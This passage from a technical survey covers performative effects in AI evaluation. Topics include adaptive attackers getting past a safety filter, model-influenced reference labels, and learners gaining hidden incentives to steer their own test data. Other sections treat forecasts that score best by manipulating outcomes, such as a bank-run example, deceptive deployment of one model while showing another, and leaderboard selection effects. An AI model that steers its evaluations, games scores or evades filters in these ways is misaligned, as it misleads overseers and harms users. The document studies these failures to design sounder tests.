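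An evaluator should match the test to how quickly attackers and the developer are expected to adapt in use. If a model will stay unchanged for months, testers need a long time with a frozen copy. If the developer can update a filter within hours, the testers and the developer should take turns, and the evaluator should record how much gets through the filter before each fix.

### Fixed and adaptive attack tests

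A fixed attack set measures a model's cross-risk, because its authors wrote the attacks against another model or against none. Attackers who have studied the model under test measure its performative risk. The filter example shows how much the two can differ. The table gives the share of attacks that succeed against three cutoffs, along with the share of ordinary requests refused:

| Cutoff | Undisguised attacks | Attacks written against the 0.8 filter | Adaptive attackers, reach 0.25 | Adaptive attackers, reach 0.5 | Ordinary requests refused |
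| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

"Reach" is how far attackers can lower a request's suspicion score. The 0.7 filter stops every attack in both fixed sets and refuses no ordinary requests, so an evaluator with only those sets would choose it over the 0.5 filter. But attackers with a reach of 0.5 get past the 0.7 filter every time. The second set exposes the weakness of the 0.8 filter only because it was written against that filter.

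Adaptive testing can also mislead if the testers have too little time or skill. Attackers with a reach of 0.25 never get past the filter at 0.7, so it also gets a perfect score in their test. Attackers with more resources can do everything that those with fewer can, and perhaps more. Apart from sampling and judging errors, the success rate in a limited test is therefore a lower bound on what better-equipped attackers could achieve. The evaluator should report the testers' time, number of tries and access to the system with the result.

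Some real attackers may achieve less than the testers do. Podimata notes that people seldom know the full decision rule they face, and that researchers have not settled on a standard model of partial knowledge. Testers who can read a filter's exact scores may find attacks that outsiders would miss. An evaluator can measure the effect of inside information by running one test with it and another with only the access that outsiders have.

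Fixed sets are still useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Adaptive testers should start with them, since real attackers can also reuse old attacks.

### When attacks shift abruptly

The shift x − εθ is smooth because applicants benefit from every small reduction in their score. Podimata contrasts this with models in which people care only about passing a threshold. In those models, people who can reach the threshold with little enough effort move just past it, and everyone else stays where they are. The filter's attackers behave this way: with a cutoff of 0.51, they all move to just below 0.51, but with a cutoff of 0.50, they all stay at 1. Changing the cutoff by 0.01 moves the attacks by 0.49, so no finite ε describes the reaction. The same is true of a benchmark suite that its makers replace when a threshold is reached.

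Differences between attackers can smooth out this jump. If their reach is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7, lowering the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.59 makes 2% of attackers give up and return to 1, while another 58% move down by 0.01. The average movement is about 0.014, or 1.4 per unit of change in the cutoff. A gradual response is therefore plausible for a large, varied group of attackers who work independently.

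That reasoning fails when attackers learn from each other. Suppose someone discovers and publishes a disguise that lowers any score by 0.7. The filter with a cutoff of 0.5 goes from stopping every attack to stopping none, although the model has not changed. To allow for this, the distribution map would have to depend on what attackers know as well as on θ.

Text also has no natural equivalent of a small shift in a number. Podimata describes an alternative, the manipulation graph, in which each point is a possible input and each link is a change that people know how to make. The cost of reaching an input is the sum of the costs along the path to it. A discovery adds a link, which can bring a distant and very damaging input within reach of everyone at once.

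Such a change is hard to predict from past rounds. An estimate of ε from several rounds without a new attack method describes how attackers adjust known methods, but puts no limit on the effect of a method that nobody has found yet. The evaluator should date every adaptive result, record which weaknesses the testers knew about, and repeat the test when a new weakness becomes public, even if the developer has not released a new model.

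## Reference data that models have changed

Many evaluations score a model by how closely its prose matches human prose, its labels match those of human annotators, or its choices match people's votes and forecasts. These scores are misleading if the human data have already become more like the model's output.

Suppose that people answer a question with 1 on some scale and a model answers 0, so the gap is 1. Then a share s = 0.3 of the people who supply the reference start copying the model's answer. The average reference falls to 0.7, and so does the measured gap, although the model has not changed. In general,

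measured gap = (1 − s) × true gap.

This is a concept shift, since the question stays the same and the answer key changes. An evaluator who knows s can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − s. If the evaluator knows only that s lies between 0.2 and 0.4, a measured gap of 0.7 implies a true gap between 0.875 and 1.17.

The shift also distorts comparisons between models. A rival model that answers 1.4 is 0.4 away from people's original answer, while the first model is 1 away. Measured from the shifted answer of 0.7, both gaps are 0.7, and if s rises any further, the first model has the smaller gap. The model that people copy most therefore has an advantage, even if its developer never sought one.

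Forecasting tests partly avoid the problem, because the evaluator can score the model against what happened. But if the human forecasters have read the model's forecasts, comparing them with the model still understates the difference between the two.

### How far human text and labels have moved

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for their detectors' errors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, which many other well-connected sites link to, and 27.5% on the least central. An evaluator can't use these figures directly as s, because they count pages that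 contain any such text. But they suggest that a sample of "human" text from small commercial sites needs more checking than one from well-known institutions.

In scientific writing, some words typical of ChatGPT have become rarer while others have kept spreading. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" became rarer from April 2024, soon after researchers had flagged such words as typical of ChatGPT. "Significant", which is too common to arouse much suspicion, kept rising. Another group had attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Because the decline began before that release, Geng and Trotta think that authors started avoiding the words.

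*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same words over a longer period in the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 words on a published list of words associated with AI writing, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old rate in 2026. Someone who screened papers for "delve" would conclude that authors had stopped using language models by 2026.

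Language models may be changing how people speak, not just the text they paste. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT uses especially often became abruptly more common after its release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a weaker effect in unscripted speech than in writing. It also points out that nobody can observe how people would have spoken without language models, and that the models may only have sped up existing trends.

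Paid online workers supply many of the labels that evaluators use, and estimates of how many of these workers use language models vary widely. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey in mid-2025 and suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific of using one, but over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk.

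Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the workers' submissions. Although 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of the 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. Most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers could not see, but s is still probably small for a typical Prolific study. It can be far larger on another platform or for a task that a chatbot does well.

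Evaluators can also change the labels by showing annotators a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. They scored GPT-4 by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong labels. GPT-4's output scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Its shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.53 to 0.21, roughly as if s were 0.6. Annotators accepted most of the suggestions even when the screen said they came from an AI.

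Using a different model for the suggestions would not fully solve this. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unassisted labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, because the two models tend to agree with each other more than with people. Reference labels that have shifted towards one model's can therefore inflate other models' scores too.

### When generated data return to training

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about data feedback loops. Models repeatedly trained on generated data can lose parts of the original distribution, a process known as model collapse.

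The main reply is that this depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model learning partly or wholly from its predecessor's output. The error rose from model to model when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the earlier stories and added the generated ones.

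Their analysis of linear models explains the difference. When newly generated data replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of sampling error, so the total grows without limit. When the new data is added to the old, the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If developers replace the old data with ever larger sets of purely generated data, the additions shrink only as 1/i, so the total grows more slowly but still without limit.

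*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that a retraining loop can be stable without new real data if the first model is good enough and each round reuses enough of the original data. But a stable loop can still make models worse. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, an image model's error kept rising slowly even when generated data was added to the real data instead of replacing it, and its generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating generated data leads to a worse final model than training on real data alone. The evidence for language models is also limited, because the largest one that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested had 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as "real" data.

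*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines when a model amplifies a bias because its outputs become part of later training data. Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new photo a nurse, which raises the share of nurse labels in the next training set. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned will keep the share at two thirds.

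Their condition for stability is calibration, which here means that the model's output has nearly the same bias as its training data. Suppose that h new human labels and g labels from the model join the data each round. If the output's bias never differs from that of the training data by more than some calibration error, and this error does not grow as the data accumulate, the total drift is at most

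(h + g)/h × calibration error.

If the calibration error is 2 percentage points, the bias can drift by at most 4 points when people supply half of the new labels and at most 10 points when they supply a fifth.

In one experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used pictures of activities for which about 70% of the labels were female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so even with people supplying half of the new labels, the limit on the drift was 40 points, too loose to rule out any increase. After 16 rounds, the female share was 95% when people supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied a fifth. In another experiment, on recognising animals and vehicles, the model was much better calibrated, and the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by less than a point over 90 rounds. Accuracy improved over the same rounds because the dataset kept growing, so an evaluator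 who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drift.

### Mixtures of real and generated text

Hardt extends the stable-signal theory from an earlier section to language models, with real text as the stable signal. Let P* be the distribution of the next word in real text, and Pₜ the model's prediction in round t. If a share u of the training data is fresh real text and the rest comes from the latest model, a model that fits its data perfectly becomes

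Pₜ₊₁ = uP* + (1 − u)Pₜ.

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and real text by 1 − u. With u = 0.1, the gap halves in about seven rounds.

The gap can still close if the fresh share shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the gap left after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), so the effect of the model's starting point fades toward zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is only about 0.64, and the gap never falls below half its original size.

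Keeping all past generated data makes forgetting much slower. If each round adds h units of real text and g units of generated text to a growing pool, the gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−h/(h+g)). For an initial pool as large as one round's addition, the numbers of rounds needed to halve the gap are:

| Fresh share of new data | Only the latest model's output | All past data kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
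| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 45 |
| 10% | 7 | about 1,500 |

This result is compatible with the finding that accumulation prevents collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start from data they treat as real and study the sampling errors that build up afterwards. Hardt assumes unlimited data, which rules out sampling errors, and asks how quickly a model loses a fault it had at the start. In that setting, a model that trains only on its own output stays unchanged, so it does not collapse.

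The same mixture can hide the fault from an evaluator. If the test text comes from the next round's mixture, with u = 0.1, nine tenths of it matches the model exactly, so the measured gap is only a tenth of the true one. This is the calculation from the start of the section with s = 0.9.

The changes in writing and labelling suggest that new human data no longer follow the original distribution. Hardt assumes that they still do, as do Taori and Hashimoto. If a model wrote a fifth of the text counted as new human data, a dataset recorded as 10% new human data contains only 8%.

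### Keeping a human reference

The simplest way to keep models from affecting reference data is to use text written before chatbots spread. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, uses emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages from before ChatGPT. Such text is easy to get, but it limits what the test can measure. *SlopBench* compares models with general norms for each kind of writing because it has no human answers to its 112 prompts.

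A frozen reference also becomes outdated. At the conference that Kosch and colleagues studied, a standard readability score fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 28.3 in 2023, before any of the authors could have used ChatGPT, and then to 18.6 in 2026. With a reference from 2020, the early part of that decline would look like a difference between people and models.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) instead uses current text, measuring how much the writing of AI agents differs from Reddit posts from January to May 2026. It excludes deleted posts and accounts whose names suggest a bot, but this would not remove posts that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

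An evaluator can use both an old reference and a current one, but the true gap may not lie between the two measurements. In the opening example, suppose that people who ignore the model would have drifted from 1 to 0.9 anyway. The true gap is then 0.9, while the old reference gives 1 and a current one with s = 0.3 gives 0.63. If people had instead drifted to 1.1, the true gap would be 1.1, but the old reference would still give 1 and the current one would give 0.77, so both measurements would be too low.

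Provenance records, which document who produced each item, when and with what help, make current data more trustworthy but are hard to reconstruct later. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a detector that classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared that detector with its own on the reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers. The first detector classified 24% of these reviews as fully AI-generated, and the second classified 5%. Their estimates of the share written without AI were closer, at 44% and 34%.

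Xu and Malkin instead recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs while people answered. Pasting was a fairly reliable sign that someone had used a language model, although they had no certain record of who had. Such logging reduces participants' privacy, and stricter controls can make the data worse, as disabling copy and paste did on Mechanical Turk. The logs should also cover multiple-choice answers and ratings, which Prolific's detector does not check. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved such answers. Tracking each worker across studies would also help, since leaving out the 5% who used ChatGPT on the most submissions would have cut the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%.

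The third protection is a sample of people who work without seeing any model's output. Withholding suggestions did not slow annotators down in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 with them, partly because those with suggestions had an extra question to answer. The evaluator still has to pay for labels that a model could produce almost for free, so the sample will usually be small. With 200 items, the 95% margin of error on an agreement rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. A sample of that size can detect an effect as large as the one Schroeder and colleagues found, but not the influence of a few assisted workers.

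Unassisted people also make mistakes that a model could catch. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, annotators working through large batches often missed about half of the cases where a label applied. They were therefore shown the model's output, but only after recording their own judgment. An evaluator who keeps both the first and final labels can measure how much the model changed the labels, and have experts check a sample of the changes to see which were corrections.

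Even this sample shows only how people judge and write now, after years of exposure to language models. It is the right reference for testing whether a model suits today's readers, but testing how far models have changed human writing requires the dated reference.

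## Higher scores from moving the test

A model can gain on its rivals without answering any better if the data move towards it, as when annotators copy its labels. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate such gains from real improvement by splitting performative risk into two parts. If the model φ produced the current data and a developer replaces it with θ, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

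The first term is the new model's risk on the current data, and lowering it is learning. The term in brackets is how much the new model's risk changes when its own data replace the current data. If this change is negative, the developer has gained by steering.

In the biased-coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model is θ = 0.25, with a performative risk of 0.1875. If the developer replaces it with the optimal model, θ = 1/3, the risk on the old tosses rises to 0.1944. The coin then leans further towards the forecast, which lowers the risk by 0.0111, to 0.1833, and accounts for the whole improvement over the stable model.

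The order of the two changes affects the size of each part but not the conclusion here. If the coin moves first, the old model's risk falls to 0.1792, and switching to the new model then raises the risk to 0.1833.

Steering in this sense doesn't have to be intentional. A developer who retrains from θ = 0.2 to θ = 0.25 is only trying to fit the current tosses. Learning lowers the risk from 0.1940 to 0.1925, and the coin's reaction lowers it by another 0.0050, so about three quarters of the gain comes from a shift in the data that the developer didn't intend.

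### When a learner has an incentive to steer

A learning method may not produce models that influence their test data until someone changes how it selects models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training.

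In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers that both average zero. Predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected squared error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected loss. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never predicted more than 0.5 for that number, because each update depends only on the current loss.

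The result changed with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to steer. Because selection happens after the data have moved, a learner that steers by chance scores better, and the method copies it.

In the second test, each learner plays a game against its own past self. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so they should always have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead, even when it selected among learners after every step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any such selection. It tended to repeat its actions, so it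 mostly received the reward for cooperating when it had also cooperated in the previous round, and it therefore estimated cooperation to be as valuable as defection. Setting a learner to maximise only its current reward is thus not a reliable way to prevent steering.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, "context swapping", which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that steers then makes the next step easier for another learner instead of itself. Context swapping reduced steering to nearly normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where the articles shown changed readers' interests and which readers stayed. In that simulation, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed the readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained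 this way had changed the readers more than equally accurate recommenders trained without it.

A company selects in the same way when it tests many models and keeps those that score best after a benchmark has changed in response to them. An automated researcher does too when it chooses training methods by such scores. Neither needs to understand how the benchmark changes. Choosing candidates by their scores on items they can't affect removes the incentive to shift the benchmark.

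### Why honest forecasts stop scoring best

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as they do under squared error. This guarantee assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes, which McCarthy stated in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world when that assumption fails.

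The reason is visible in a formula that Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) use in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. If a forecaster reports the probability p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecast's error and the second is the outcome's unpredictability. When q is fixed, the forecast can change only the first term, so an honest forecast scores best. When q follows p, a forecaster can start from an accurate forecast and exaggerate slightly. The error grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the unpredictability falls in direct proportion to it, so a small exaggeration improves the score unless q is 1/2 or already at 0 or 1. When X = +1, the coin's stable forecast of 0.75 has no error and an unpredictability of 0.1875. The optimal forecast of 0.833 has an error term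 of 0.0044 and an unpredictability of 0.1789.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if they expect a run, so its probability is

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, because each makes a run as likely as predicted. But a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error. It makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%. An AI trained to minimise this error would therefore make a run very likely.

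Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, their bounds are

|p − q| ≤ ε|p − 1/2|

and, if ε is below 1,

|p − p*| ≤ ε|p − 1/2|/(1 − ε),

where p* is the only forecast that comes true. The coin meets both bounds exactly. Its optimal forecast is 0.067 from the true probability and 0.083 from the stable forecast. With ε = 0.2, no best-scoring forecast can be wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

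Other scoring rules can make the error for a yes-or-no outcome arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. For example, an expert might earn millions of dollars for a good forecast near 2/3 and a few cents for one near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

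Another remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for the forecast's effects. If each update treats the current outcome probabilities as fixed, as repeated retraining does, the forecaster can settle only on a forecast that matches the probabilities it produces. In the bank example, retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

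Whether minimising performative risk makes forecasts more biased depends on what it is compared with. Tsoy and colleagues consider a drug that works better when patients believe in it. Suppose its cure rate is a weighted average, with four fifths of the weight on a fixed 70% and one fifth on the forecast. A forecast of 70% is then correct. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 76.7%, which raises the cure rate to 71.3%. Patients benefit slightly, but anyone comparing drugs sees a forecast that overstates the cure rate by more than 5 percentage points.

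When outcomes move away from the forecast, as with traffic, minimising performative risk can reduce bias. Suppose a road would be the quieter of two on 70% of days, and forecasting this draws drivers to it, with a reaction as strong as in the drug example. If the forecaster ignores this reaction and says 70%, the road is the quieter one on only 62% of days. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 61.4%, which makes the road the quieter one on 63.7% of days. These results assume a yes-or-no outcome and a linear reaction.

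### Showing one model and using another

The optimal model in the coin example is a compromise, because the same θ must both move the coin and predict it. A developer with a separate model for each job would do better. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg et al., 2026) studies institutions that show people one model, θ_D, and make decisions with another, θ_M. For example, a bank's website might let applicants try out a credit model that the bank does not use for loan decisions. People react to the model they see, so the institution's risk is the cross-risk Risk(θ_M, D(θ_D)).

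If a developer shows θ = 1/3 in the coin example but uses θ = 0.267, the private forecast matches the coin's actual probabilities and the risk falls from 0.1833 to 0.1789. Showing a more extreme model lowers the risk further. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues allow θ up to 1, so the developer does best by showing θ = 1 and using θ = 0.4, for a risk of 0.09. But any θ above 0.5 gives probabilities above 100%, which would expose the deception. If θ can't exceed 0.5, the developer would announce that heads is certain when X = +1 and privately forecast 80%. The risk would be 0.16, still lower than any honest model's.

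They prove that an institution with a strongly convex loss can always lower its risk in this way when the performatively optimal model is not stable. To test whether fear of discovery would protect users, they also penalise the institution for the difference between the two models. In simulations of pricing and lending, penalties small enough to preserve the institution's performance left a large difference between the models, so the institution had little reason to choose a larger penalty.

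The same trick would work on a reactive benchmark. In the earlier comparison of two models, B failed 25% of the items aimed at it but 10% of those aimed at A. If B's developer let the item writers study A and then submitted B for scoring, B's reported error rate would fall by 15 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore check that the writers studied the same model that is scored and released.

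### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Steering can also raise a model's accuracy by making people worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because the model predicts they will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

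The usual measure of accuracy, AUC, would not reveal the mistake. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counted as half. Suppose the two groups are equally large and, when everyone is treated, 60% of slow-growth patients and 40% of fast-growth patients survive six months. The AUC is then 0.60. If the fast-growth patients go untreated, their survival rate falls to 20%, which raises the AUC to 0.71 and lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%.

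A good decision can also lower a model's score. Suppose a model sorts patients into two equally large groups, and 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group have heart attacks. If a clinic starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their rate of heart attacks, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their AUC fell would withdraw this one.

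In both examples, checking calibration (comparing predicted risks with actual rates) would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either it changed no treatments or the changes made no difference to outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

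### Private tests and public leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Some of the researchers had submitted competing models to the site for the company Cohere. The researchers describe several ways a developer's score could rise, only some of which involve a change in the test.

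The best-known finding is that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of several scores may be highest by chance. If a company tested 27 identical copies with that margin, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

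Singh and colleagues' simulations are less reliable evidence of the effect's size, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. According to The Decoder, they also dispute that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that the first reply does not address the main problem, that a company can use private scores to choose which version to release. If the published score used only votes cast after that choice, luck in the private tests would not inflate it, but the company could still have picked the version that best suited Arena's users.

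Selection also inflates scores on benchmarks that do not change in response to models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that correcting for it changes the top score by more than one percentage point on 7 of 14 leaderboards. On 12 of the 14, the leading model was not clearly better than the second-place model.

Training on Arena's data also raised scores. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On Arena prompts scored by an AI judge, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. All three versions faced the same prompts, so the improvement came from learning, but it did not carry over to MMLU. Companies with more models on the site also get more data to learn from. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models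 together received about 30%.

The operators changed the test by choosing which models to show. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI was in 34% of contests, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, the mix of prompts changed halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, because its results came only from the old mix. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the user experience.

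None of these findings shows a developer deliberately changing what users ask. The site's operators did change it at least once, perhaps by accident, when they introduced a Chinese leaderboard in March 2024. The share of Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% that month, and later fell back to 6.2%.

### Recognising steering

The typical sign of steering is that models improve on their own tests but not on an anchor set. In the coin example, tosses from before any release can serve as the anchor set. Moving from θ = 0.2 to 0.25 and then to 1/3 lowers the risk on each model's own tosses but raises it on the anchor set.

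Narrow training and luck can produce a similar pattern. To tell them apart, the evaluator can score the old model on the new items and the new model on fresh items of the same kind:

| Why the new model scored higher | Old model on the new items | New model on the anchor set | New model on fresh items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General improvement | Same as before | Better than the old model | Gain remains |
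| Training for this kind of test | Same as before | No better | Gain remains |
| Luck in selection | Same as before | No better | Gain disappears |
| The test became easier | Better than before | No better | Gain remains |

In the last case, the evaluator still has to rule out outside drift, for example by withholding the new model from some item writers. Several causes can act at once, so real results will rarely match a single row.

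An anchor set can make a good safeguard look bad if it leaves out attacks from people who adapt. In the earlier filter example, lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5 was the right choice and reduced the loss on the filter's own traffic from 1 to 1/6. But on an anchor set of ordinary requests and undisguised attacks, the loss rose from 0 to 1/6. An anchor set for a safety test therefore needs some attacks from people who adapted to earlier safeguards.

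Sometimes changing the data is the purpose of a prediction. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision. If drivers avoid 90 of every 100 collisions it predicts, only 10% of its predictions come true, but it has prevented 90 crashes. Its developers should judge it by comparing how often drivers crash with and without it.
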